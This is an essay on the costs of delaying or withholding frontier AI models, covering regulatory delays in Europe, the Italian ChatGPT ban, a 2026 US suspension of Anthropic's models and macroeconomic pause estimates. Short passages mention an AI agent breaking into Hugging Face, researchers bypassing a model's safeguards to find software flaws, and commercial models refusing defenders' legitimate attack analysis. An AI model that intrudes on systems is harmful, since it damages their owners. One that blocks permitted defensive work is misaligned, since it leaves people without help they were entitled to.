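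These percentages include both late and missing models, and they count a minor update as much as a flagship. Britain never had to wait for the best model available at the time, as ranked by a combined benchmark score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic held back the web version of Claude 3 Opus. European developers could still use the model from the first day through its API, which lets other software connect to it, so people whose employers had built Claude into their own software didn't have to wait.

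Meta had the highest rate, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in Britain. Delays across the four companies have generally become rarer, and GovAI found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026, so an eight-year average is a poor guide to how long Europeans wait today. GovAI suggests that the companies have become better at complying and that regulators have clarified how the law applies.

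Some models now go only to organizations the developer has vetted, so a count of public releases misses delays in access to them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got Anthropic's Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). GovAI thinks American national security concerns may now be a bigger barrier to European access than European regulation.

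### Privacy law, competition law and company tactics

Most of the regulatory delays came from data protection law, especially its limits on training models with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video were affected more than text-only models. In January 2025, for example, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in the EU and Britain.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed any model. Figueiredo (2026) notes in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers cautioned readers about this finding. The act's duties for general-purpose models also covered only the last ten months of the data, and the EU couldn't enforce them until August 2026. By November, the European Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter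 #115*). The 11% is mostly an effect of privacy law, so it can't be used to estimate what AI safety rules cost.

Britain has broadly the same data protection law as the EU, so the difference between 7% and 11% probably comes from how regulators apply it. GovAI blames the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance. Arnal, in *AI at Risk in the EU*, also blames implementation and points out that Britain quickly decided that Meta could train its generative model.

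It is still hard to say how much of a given delay the law caused. Meta launched its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023, in India in June 2024, in Britain that October and in the EU in April 2025 (Kroet, *No downside for EU consumers from blocking tech giants' AI tools*). Meta said the EU launch took longer than expected because the Irish regulator had questions about its use of personal data. But the Indian launch came nine months after the American one, and India isn't subject to EU law. If Meta would have launched in the EU no earlier than in India even without European rules, those rules account for at most ten of the EU's 19 months of delay.

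The most prominent recent delay involves competition law and a company outside GovAI's data. In June 2026 Apple said it would not launch Siri AI, its rebuilt voice assistant, on iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to give rivals equal access. Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, reports both sides. Apple says the Commission would require it to open users' data to any assistant without essential protections, and rejected its plan for a gradual rollout over 18 months. The Commission says the act doesn't stop the launch and that Apple only asked for an 18-month exemption. Europeans can still use Siri AI on a Mac or a Vision headset, according to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*.

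Apple has a motive for blaming the act, since it had already asked the EU to repeal it (Apple, 2025). According to *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026), the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman sees the delay as a way of putting pressure on Brussels and thought in October that another five months was the best case. Meta (2026) has asked the EU to stop working on new digital laws until it has reviewed and reformed the existing ones. The companies' explanations may still be true, but GovAI's judgements rest on public sources, which presumably include many such explanations, so its figure of 56 out of 68 may be too high.

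Users still lose out when a delay is tactical, and how much of the delay to blame on the rule depends on what we compare it with. Without the Digital Markets Act, Apple would have nothing to protest and would presumably launch Siri AI everywhere, so by that comparison the whole delay counts. If we instead assume that Apple builds a compliant version as fast as it can, only the time its engineers need counts.

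### Do Europeans lose much by waiting?

Some consumer groups say Europeans don't lose out when AI products arrive late. Sébastien Pant of the European consumer organization BEUC told Kroet that if a company can't guarantee that its AI product respects the law, the product isn't safe to release and consumers "are not missing out". Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group noyb said that people using Facebook don't expect the company to train AI on their data, and that data protection is a fundamental right. But Euroconsumers, which represents consumers in four countries, asked the authorities for clearer guidance so that Europeans wouldn't be deprived of new AI. Apple (2025) argues that Europeans lose the choice to use its latest technology when features are late.

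Pant's argument combines a cost and a benefit that should be counted separately. People who would have enjoyed Meta AI in 2024 lost something by waiting, even though the gain to people whose posts stayed out of the training data may well be larger.

A better reason to expect a small loss is that Europeans could use other chatbots in the meantime, so they lost only what Meta AI would have added. This reason is weaker for Siri AI if rival assistants can't access as much on an iPhone.

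The benefits of the rules are no better measured than the losses. According to *The EU's Digital Markets Act* (Markeviciute, 2026), the Commission's 83-page review of the law doesn't appear to contain a quantified cost-benefit assessment. The review gives some figures on competition, such as a 250% rise in new users for Aloha, a small browser, but that rise doesn't measure how much better off those users are.

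### A 30-day wait and a 90-day wait

GovAI counted releases, and turning a delay into dollars takes several more numbers that nobody has measured. The following example uses invented ones to find out which of them matters most. Suppose that:

- the new model is the best available for 180 days, until a better one replaces it on a fixed date;
- 50 million people use it from the day it comes out;
- each of them gets $10 a month more from it than from the previous model, like the translator in the earlier example;
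- without the rule, the company would release it as soon as it was finished;
- the wait neither improves the model nor prevents any harm.

The model then adds $500 million of value a month, or $3 billion over its six months. Because the end date is fixed, a 30-day wait costs $0.5 billion, a sixth of the total, and a 90-day wait costs $1.5 billion, half of it. The table changes one assumption at a time.

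| Changed assumption | 30-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| The new model is worth only $1 a month more than the old one | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| People have no older model, so the full $40 a month counts | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| The company would have tested for 28 days anyway | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| The model leads for 60 days instead of 180 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Use grows steadily from zero, reaching 100 million people after 180 days | 0.92 | 2.25 |

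*Cost of the wait in billions of dollars, without discounting.*

The marginal value of a new model affects the estimate most. Raising it from $1 to $40 a month multiplies the cost of delay by 40, whereas tripling the wait only triples it. This value is one of the hardest inputs to observe, because people may pay the same subscription price before and after a new model arrives. Discounting, even at 11% a year, would lower the 90-day figure by less than 2%.

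The extra delay from a 30-day wait also depends heavily on how long developers would have tested anyway. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests of serious risks, as quoted in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. If developers already tested for that long, which is the 28 calendar days in the table, a 30-day rule would add only two days and a 90-day rule would add 62.

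The estimate also depends on the fixed end date. If the rule delays the next model by 30 days too, this model's benefits all come 30 days later, and the loss on it is only about $7 million at a 3% discount rate. But people then spend an extra month using this model when they could have had a better one, which is also a loss. If each generation is worth $10 a month more than the last, a permanent 30-day rule costs about $0.5 billion per generation. At two generations a year, that is $1 billion annually.

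### Who finds a substitute first?

The example treats all 50 million users alike. If the model is good at finding flaws in software, some of those users are attackers. The rule is meant to delay them, but it also delays the people who repair software. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines what happens when attackers find another way to get access sooner than the people who repair software do.

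In Commey's model, a laboratory restricts access to a finished AI system that works for both attack and defence. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organized criminals, look for a substitute. They might steal the system, train a copy on its outputs, buy access through an intermediary or use a comparable foreign model. Defenders, such as people who maintain open-source software, also look for a substitute but often have fewer ways to get one.

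In Commey's model, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. The baseline rate is 0.95 a year for adversaries, who wait about 1.05 years, and 0.70 a year for defenders, who wait about 1.43 years. Commey chose these rates as illustrations and didn't estimate them from data.

The total time a group can expect to spend with a substitute, with later years counting for less, is:

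A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

Here ρ is the discount rate. A always rises with λ, so restriction gives adversaries a relative advantage exactly when their λ is higher than the defenders' λ. At Commey's discount rate of 35% a year, A is 2.09 years for adversaries and 1.90 years for defenders, which gives adversaries an advantage of about two months.

After a year of restriction, an adversary has a 61% chance of having found a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance. Immediate release would therefore have made a difference to 39% of adversaries and 50% of defenders. If the system is equally useful to both, releasing it helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers.

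That advantage takes time to build, which matters for waits as short as those in the example. At the same rates, only 8% of adversaries and 6% of defenders would have a substitute after 30 days, rising to 21% and 16% after 90 days, so a short wait would hold back most of both groups.

Commey gives reasons not to release every system. A third group, opportunistic attackers, has little skill or money and almost no chance of finding a substitute, so releasing the system gives them nearly its full power. The system may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the system is five times as useful to them, so they still gain more from its release.

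Once defenders have access, they also have to test a repair and get people to install it before it protects anyone. If the laboratory publishes the system's weights, the trained numbers that anyone can download and run, it can never take them back.

Commey compares four policies. In the baseline case, where adversaries are faster, the best policy gives selected defenders a 1.72-year head start and then publishes the weights with safeguards. Publishing with safeguards immediately is a close second, followed by keeping access restricted and then by publishing with minimal safeguards. Commey warns against reading 1.72 years as a recommendation, since it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum.

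Across 2,048 other combinations of assumptions, immediate publication with safeguards is best in 44%, the head start in 31%, restricted access in 18% and minimal safeguards in 7%. These shares aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on which assumptions Commey includes. Restricted access is best in 8% of cases when the assumed ranges are narrow and 32% when they are wide. The model is also about publishing weights, while most proposed waiting rules concern products that stay on a company's own computers, where the company can monitor customers and cut them off.

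There is little evidence on how long substitutes actually take to arrive. Commey cites a July 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models match closed models released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) argues that a company's restraint holds only until open models catch up.

If a good enough open model arrives after about six months, adversaries and defenders get access to it on the same day. Both would then wait much less than in Commey's baseline, and the difference between their waits could shrink. The calculation leaves this out because it treats the two groups' searches as independent. But not everyone who can download a model can run it. The developer of Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, recommends at least 64 specialized chips, more than most small defenders have.

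Safeguards can block defenders from using a model even when it is on sale. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When the company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own machines. Commey points out that this is one incident, and that there is no record of how often such refusals happen or how long it takes to get around them.

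A head start helps defenders only if they can use it in time. Commey assumes that selected defenders take about five months on average to turn access into working protection. On the baseline numbers, a 30-day head start gives a defender an 18% chance of finishing before the public release and before an adversary finds a substitute. With 90 days, the chance is 42%. A defender who gets access three months after the others, as ENISA did with Mythos 5, would have almost no head start left.

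## What happens to people's work when an AI model is taken away?

The most important number in the example of a 30-day wait, how much more people get from a new model than from the old one, was invented. One way to measure it is to see what happens when people lose a model they already use. Italy's privacy regulator shut Italians out of ChatGPT for four weeks in 2023, and in June 2026 the United States made Anthropic take its two newest models offline for 19 days.

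### Why a sudden loss is useful evidence

Comparing people who use a new model with people who don't is a poor way to measure its value, because keen and skilled programmers tend to try new tools first and might get more done with any model. They also start on different days, perhaps because they have a new project. A ban takes the model away from everybody on the same day, usually for a reason unrelated to how their work is going.

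Economists call an event like this a natural experiment. The research review *AI and jobs* (2025) notes that natural experiments are more realistic than controlled trials, but that researchers often can't see how people did on individual tasks.

Work also changes from week to week for other reasons, so researchers need a comparison group. Suppose Italy bans a chatbot and France doesn't:

| | Week before the ban | First week of the ban |
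|---|---|---|
| Tasks finished by Italian programmers | 50 | 44 |
| Tasks finished by French programmers | 60 | 57 |

The Italians finished 6 fewer tasks, but the French, who still had access to the model, also finished 3 fewer, perhaps because Easter was coming. Difference-in-differences, the method economists used to compare American and British drug research, subtracts the French fall from the Italian one. The ban therefore reduced the Italians' output by 3 tasks, or 6% of what they finished before it.

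It doesn't matter that the French did more to begin with, as long as the Italians would also have finished 3 fewer tasks without the ban.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI discovered a flaw that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Eleven days later, the Italian data protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' personal data, and the company blocked access to ChatGPT from Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to OpenAI training models on their data. The ban was unexpected and unrelated to how much ChatGPT helped people at work.

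Kreitmeir and Raschky reported within three weeks, in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), that Italian programmers' output had fallen by about half for two working days and then recovered. A year later they replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which found no overall fall. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed more programmers for longer and found a 6.4% fall. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied share prices instead.

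| | Sample | What they measured | Period | Change during the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | About 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France | Chance of publishing a software release | Two working days before and after | Down about 50% for those who listed an employer or other organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second paper | Over 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Chance of doing any productive work on a given day | Four working days before and after | No clear change overall, up about 8% for the less experienced |
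| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal | Number of new projects, code changes and proposed changes | Sixteen weeks | Down 6.4% |
| Bertomeu and colleagues | 228 Italian companies and 228 similar European ones | Share returns | The four weeks of the ban | About 9% lower for companies more exposed to AI |

All the programmers used GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. The researchers could see only the programmers' work in public projects, so the results leave out most of the code that companies write for themselves.

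### What fell by half

The 50% in the first paper refers to software releases, the finished versions that programmers publish for others to download. On an average day, 2.4% of the programmers who listed an organisation published one. In the first two working days of the ban, that share fell by 1.2 percentage points. This was the only statistically significant result of the eight for those two days. These programmers' overall activity on GitHub didn't clearly change, and nothing clearly changed among those who listed no organisation.

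A release usually follows a lot of earlier work, so publishing it on Thursday instead of Monday doesn't mean half of that work was lost. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that people were busy getting around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches in Italy rose sharply for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. Use of a hard-to-block version of the Tor anonymity network was about 9% higher over the week.

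In their second paper, less experienced programmers (those who joined GitHub in 2017 or later) were slightly more likely to do productive work on a given day without ChatGPT, and projects accepted more of their code. The evidence is stronger for the increase in accepted code. Among Italian programmers of all experience levels, the chance of closing an issue (a reported bug or request) fell by about a third, so some routine work did suffer.

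ChatGPT may have been misleading beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test from that period in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong, and readers missed the errors 39% of the time. Beginners would have had the most trouble spotting those errors. They also consider that ChatGPT may simply have been a distraction. The gain peaked two days into the ban and then shrank.

Bonabi and colleagues found the opposite for beginners. The quarter of programmers who were newest to GitHub produced 15.2% less during the ban and hadn't fully recovered four weeks after it ended. More experienced programmers produced about as much as before.

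### Why the answers differ

Bonabi and colleagues' weekly figures show the largest fall, 7.9%, in the first week of the ban, when Kreitmeir and Raschky found no fall. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too few to see the effect, since software takes weeks to design, write and test. That may be true of software, but it doesn't explain why the two studies disagree about the first week.

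A likelier reason is that one team measured how much programmers produced in a day, while the other measured whether they did any work at all. A drop from eight saved changes to six would show up only in the first measure. This can't be the whole reason, since Kreitmeir and Raschky also tried counting amounts and got broadly similar results. The teams also used different comparison countries and defined beginners differently, one as the newest quarter of programmers and the other as roughly the newest half.

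Holidays may have added to the 6.4%. The fall was statistically significant in only two weeks of the ban: the week before Easter and the week of Italy's national holiday on 25 April. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days in each country, but not for extra days people take off around a holiday. But Kreitmeir and Raschky checked the week before Easter in 2022 and found no similar pattern in Italy. The 6.4% also has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10%.

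Workarounds make all these estimates too small. An Italian who reached ChatGPT through a VPN counts as someone who lost access, although they may have lost only an hour setting it up. Bonabi and colleagues tested for this by looking at only the first week, when they thought few people would have started using VPNs. But VPN searches had already jumped on the first working day, so the test is largely inconclusive.

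The two teams also disagree about which other AI tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky say the rival chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues say neither was available in Europe yet, as Bard launched there in July 2023 and Claude in May 2024. Bertomeu and colleagues give the same date for Bard, which makes Bonabi and colleagues' account more convincing. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as people type, stayed available. Programmers produced less both in languages Copilot supported and in languages it didn't, which suggests few of them switched to it.

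Neither team knew who used ChatGPT, so all the results are averages over everyone in Italy, including people who had never used it. If a third of the programmers used it and none of them got around the ban, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 19% among users.

It's hard to credit ChatGPT access with the 9.6% gain in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code, reported in the abstract of *Beyond Code*. Knowledge sharing didn't clearly fall during the ban. It rose after the ban ended, to a higher level than before the ban began, although Italians had ChatGPT in both periods.

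### Why share prices fell too far

Bertomeu and colleagues expected the ban to hurt companies whose staff could hand the most work to ChatGPT. They compared information and professional services companies with companies in less exposed industries, both in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. During the ban, the exposed Italian companies' shares fell about 9% relative to the comparison companies. The Italian market as a whole showed no clear change.

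That 9% is too large to be the value of a month of ChatGPT. If a company's shares are worth 20 times its yearly profit, losing all of its profit for a month should lower their price by only about 0.4%. Investors may have feared years of strict European rules, which would fit the fact that the shares didn't rebound when ChatGPT returned. Something else may also have happened to those companies in April.

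The same team found better evidence about work by comparing financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who followed the same Italian companies. Only the analysts in Italy lost access to ChatGPT during the ban, and they issued fewer forecasts than those abroad. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on this comparison and reports that forecasts also became less accurate.

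### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. On Friday afternoon the US government ordered the company to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The government's letter cited national security without giving details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone and left its older models running.

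The order came after Amazon researchers reported that they had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that several weaker models could find the same flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocks the method but also flags harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) notes that Washington had also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model to vetted partners.

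Programmers who lost Fable 5 still had a strong model in Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released two weeks earlier. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests how well models fix problems in real software, Fable 5 scored 80.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 69.2%. The order therefore took away about 11 points of benchmark performance.

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the order to test whether those points matter in practice. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, can add a line naming the model that helped with a piece of work. Hua used these lines to find 297 GitHub users who had worked with Fable 5 during its first three days, and 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but, as far as the data showed, never Fable 5. Hua then measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that were merged within a week.

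| | Three days with Fable 5 | During the suspension | Two weeks after its return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's share of pull requests that credit Claude | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |
| Share of all pull requests merged within a week | 94.6% | 91.8% | 90.5% |

*The 297 Fable 5 users, from Hua.*

The merge rate fell when users lost Fable 5, but it fell again when they got it back, which is hard to explain if losing the model caused the first fall. Among pull requests that identify Claude's help, the merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 than without it, relative to the control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to +4.3, so the true effect could be zero. Two periods without Fable 5, before its release and during the suspension, differed by 2.6 points, so chance can produce gaps larger than 1.4.

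Hua also looked at five occasions in 2026 when Anthropic released a better version of a model. The new versions scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro where Anthropic reported both scores. Among 1,208 programmers who switched, the merge rate changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2. These programmers chose when to switch, so this evidence is weaker in principle, but the estimate is more precise and consistent with the first result. Automated tests on the new code failed about as often as before.

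### What a merge can't show

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests, mainly because about 92% of the Fable 5 users' pull requests were merged within a week even during the suspension. A perfect model could therefore have raised that rate by only about 8 points. Hua estimates that using Fable 5 raised a pull request's chance of being merged by 2.7 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. That interval includes both slight harm and nearly the largest improvement possible.

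Merging isn't much of a test of quality either. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of those merged were merged by the person who wrote them, typically within half an hour, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge therefore mostly shows that a programmer was satisfied with their own work. If Fable 5 writes code that is easier to maintain a year later, that benefit wouldn't show up in this measure.

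It would also miss saved time. Suppose a programmer needs three hours to fix a bug with Opus 4.8 and two with Fable 5. The record shows one merged pull request either way, but with Fable 5 the programmer has gained an hour. If programmers used that time to fix more bugs, the number of pull requests should go up. Hua found that the Fable 5 users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards, so losing the model didn't visibly slow them down. But they could have used the saved time for harder problems, or gone home earlier. Descriptions of the work looked much the same throughout, though they are only a rough guide to how hard it was.

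The users had also had Fable 5 for only three days, hardly long enough to learn what it could do. After it returned, most subscribers could use only half of their weekly allowance on it until 7 July, and the new classifier interrupted some ordinary coding. A before-and-after comparison therefore sets people trying out a new model against people rationing their use of it.

Hua looked for the model's name in pull request descriptions, but only about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code include it there, so the main analysis misses nearly all such work. The pull requests that name the model had similar merge rates to the rest, so they may well be typical.

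A result that isn't statistically significant can still be consistent with a large benefit. After upgrades, programmers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests a week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. For someone whose work is worth $100,000 a year, a 2.4% gain is worth about $200 a month and a 10.2% gain about $850. The earlier example of a 30-day wait assumed a gain of $10 a month. If merged pull requests are a fair measure of output, Hua's data fit both a new model that adds nothing and one that adds 85 times as much as that example assumed.

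### Losing the newest model and losing all of them

The Italian ban took away the only leading chatbot that most people there could use, so the study of it measured roughly the total value of having one. The American order took away only the newest model and left the next best, so Hua measured the marginal value of the newest model. One can't subtract one result from the other, because the studies used different measures and the models improved greatly between 2023 and 2026. But Hua's result is a closer guide than the Italian 6.4% to the effect of a rule that holds back each new model for 30 days, because people could still use the existing models while they waited.

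A new model's marginal value is probably small when the old model can already do the job, which is Hua's main explanation for the flat merge rates. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, people mostly gave Claude tasks that were easy to check, and more than half said they could fully hand over no more than 20% of their work. A model that can solve harder problems doesn't help much if people don't use it for those problems.

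The extra ability can make a large difference where people have a use for it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations its less restricted models to find and fix flaws in software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares 13 of these organisations with 267 others. Recorded vulnerabilities rose significantly more at the 13 after they got access, and the result holds whichever one is left out. Recording more flaws doesn't necessarily make software safer, and organisations that join such a project may also put more staff on the search. Still, the result is a reason not to apply an average from everyday programming to the work for which a new model matters most.

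The estimated loss is also smaller when measured in time instead of merges. Hua cites an experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers in which each year of model progress cut the time they took on set tasks by about 8%. At that pace, being three months behind would make such tasks take about 2% longer. An effect of that size would be indistinguishable from noise in either the Italian or the American data.

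A withdrawal also differs from a delay in ways that can make an estimate too high or too low. Someone who loses a tool in the middle of a project has to find a replacement and redo the setup, as Italians did when they looked for VPNs. Europeans who waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus had no such disruption, because they had never had it. Counting this disruption would therefore overstate the cost of delay.

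But studies of short bans also miss benefits that take time to appear. ChatGPT had been out for four months when Italy lost access to it. Over a year or two, a company might reorganise its work around a new model, and a programmer might learn to hand over tasks they now do themselves. Bonabi and colleagues found a hint of this. Italians took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although that result is only weakly significant. A long delay would postpone such gains, but bans of four weeks and 19 days are too short to measure them.

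## What would slowing frontier development cost over several years?

Nobody has held back frontier AI for years, so there is no ban or outage that long to learn from. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asks how much a pause would lose per year and reports not having seen a great analysis of the question. A rough answer needs only one number, but economists disagree widely about it.

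### One year late on a growing path

Suppose an economy grows 2% a year without AI, and AI adds g percentage points to that. If AI's boost starts a year late, the economy grows 2% in the first year instead of 2 + g. From then on it grows as fast as it would have, but from a lower starting point, so output stays behind by the same proportion every year:

shortfall = g / (102 + g)

If AI adds 1 point, the shortfall is 1/103, or about 1%. If AI adds 10 points, it is 10/112, or about 9%. American output is roughly $33 trillion a year, which gives these losses:

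| AI adds to yearly growth | Output is lower by | Loss in year 1 | Loss in year 10 | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 1.0% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 points | 2.4% | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10.1 |
| 10 points | 8.9% | 3.3 | 9.2 | 57.9 |

*Cost of a one-year delay in trillions of dollars, without discounting.*

Going from 1 point to 10 multiplies the ten-year loss by 15, because the shortfall is a bigger share of a much bigger economy. Discounting at 3% a year lowers the totals to $3.2 trillion and $48 trillion, but the ratio between them stays at about 15.

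The losses stop when the delayed economy catches up with the other one. If AI raises growth for only ten years, this happens in year 11, when the delayed economy has its tenth year of fast growth and the other has already slowed down. The totals in the table are then the whole loss. If AI raises growth permanently, the delayed economy never catches up, and its output stays lower by the same proportion forever.

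### How much growth will AI add?

Slowing frontier development would have cost little so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by four Federal Reserve economists (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), finds that AI's effect on total productivity is still small. American productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI. Most companies use AI lightly or not at all. The economists still think large and lasting effects are likely later.

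In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas sees signs of AI's effect in productivity figures that statisticians revised upwards in early 2026. But companies can also raise output per hour by working their existing staff and machines harder. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that removes this effect grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%, according to CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*.

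In July 2026 the Harvard economist Jason Furman told the Chinese business outlet Yicai that AI may have added a total of about half a percentage point to growth since 2019. He expects productivity growth to rise from 1.5% a year to about 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. His forecast fits the first row of the table.

Weak results today don't rule out the other rows. A delay imposed now would mostly postpone gains from later years, which we can only forecast. In *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, Shenk (2026) finds estimates that AI will add anywhere from 0.1% to 30% to yearly growth.

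The economist Daron Acemoglu gives one of the lower estimates. He expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, in which case a one-year delay would cost about $23 billion in its first year. The OECD's models give barely 0.5% a year, and Goldman Sachs projects 1.5% a year. At the high end, growth reaches 18% a year in scenarios by the economist Anton Korinek. As a yearly rate, Korinek's figure is more than 200 times Acemoglu's. Shenk calls the gap 25-fold, but that compares Acemoglu's ten-year total with Korinek's yearly rate.

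Acemoglu and Korinek disagree mainly about which work AI can do. Acemoglu thinks AI learns tasks with a clear measure of success, such as working out a tax bill, but struggles with teaching a class or diagnosing a cough. On that view, it affects about 5% of output. Korinek thinks tasks get harder gradually and that AI will keep learning harder ones. The OECD is also cautious, but because licensing, liability and old computer systems slow adoption even when the AI works. If those are the main obstacles, delaying the next model costs less, because many organizations would not have been ready to use it.

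Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) also gives a low forecast, in which AI raises output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Growth eventually returns almost to its old rate, so in this forecast an economy that got AI later would very nearly catch up.

People at AI companies tend to expect far more growth, and Moll and Imas (2026) list some of their predictions in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Amodei has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written of growth of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic advises people to plan for an economy that doubles, which Moll and Imas read as 100% growth a year. At 30% growth, a one-year delay would cost about $9 trillion in its first year, about 400 times the cost under Acemoglu's forecast.

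Moll and Imas consider annual growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though they say this isn't a forecast. They recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time requires growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

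They accept that a textbook growth model can produce an explosion, since machines that replace workers remove the shortage of labour that normally limits growth. But for that to happen soon, five things have to be true together:

- companies automate work quickly across the whole economy;
- people keep spending heavily on what machines make, rather than on things that still need people or scarce materials;
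- somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and companies invest to produce it;
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the value;
- AI automates research itself, so that technology improves explosively.

Moll and Imas have bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. Charles Jones, an economist who left Stanford for Anthropic this summer, at least temporarily, makes a similar case in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Production depends on many linked tasks, so the slow ones that people still do limit how much fast machines can add. Jones thinks growth could eventually pass 5% a year if AI takes over nearly all of those tasks, though this would take decades.

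If normal growth is 2%, the baseline of 4 to 5% implies that AI adds 2 to 3 percentage points, which is the middle row of the table. I would not read that row as the likely cost of a pause, because it assumes that a pause delays everything AI does.

### What would carry on without new models

Guthmann writes that if frontier development stopped, developers could still adapt existing models to particular jobs, write better software around them and run them more cheaply, and companies could still reorganize their work.

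Furman thinks productivity would keep rising even if AI models never got better, because people use only a fraction of what existing models can do. He told Yicai that perhaps 10% of companies have worked out how to get large gains from AI. Most have not adopted it on any scale, and some have become less productive for now because they hired people to experiment with it.

The calculation should therefore count only the growth that depends on new models. If AI adds 2.5 percentage points to annual growth and half of that comes from wider use of today's models, a one-year pause lowers output by 1.2% instead of 2.4%. Nobody has measured that share, and it probably changes with the length of the pause, because companies have less left to gain from an old model the longer they use it.

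### What people would accept to give up AI

GDP also misses much of what users gain, because most of them pay nothing. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this gain directly by asking American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for an amount picked at random from seven between $1 and $500. The share who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average user's consumer surplus.

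In March 2026 the average was $124.50 a month. Across 115 million adult users, that comes to $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Two members of the team had earlier estimated $97 billion for 2024, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July 2026, about half a percent of American output.

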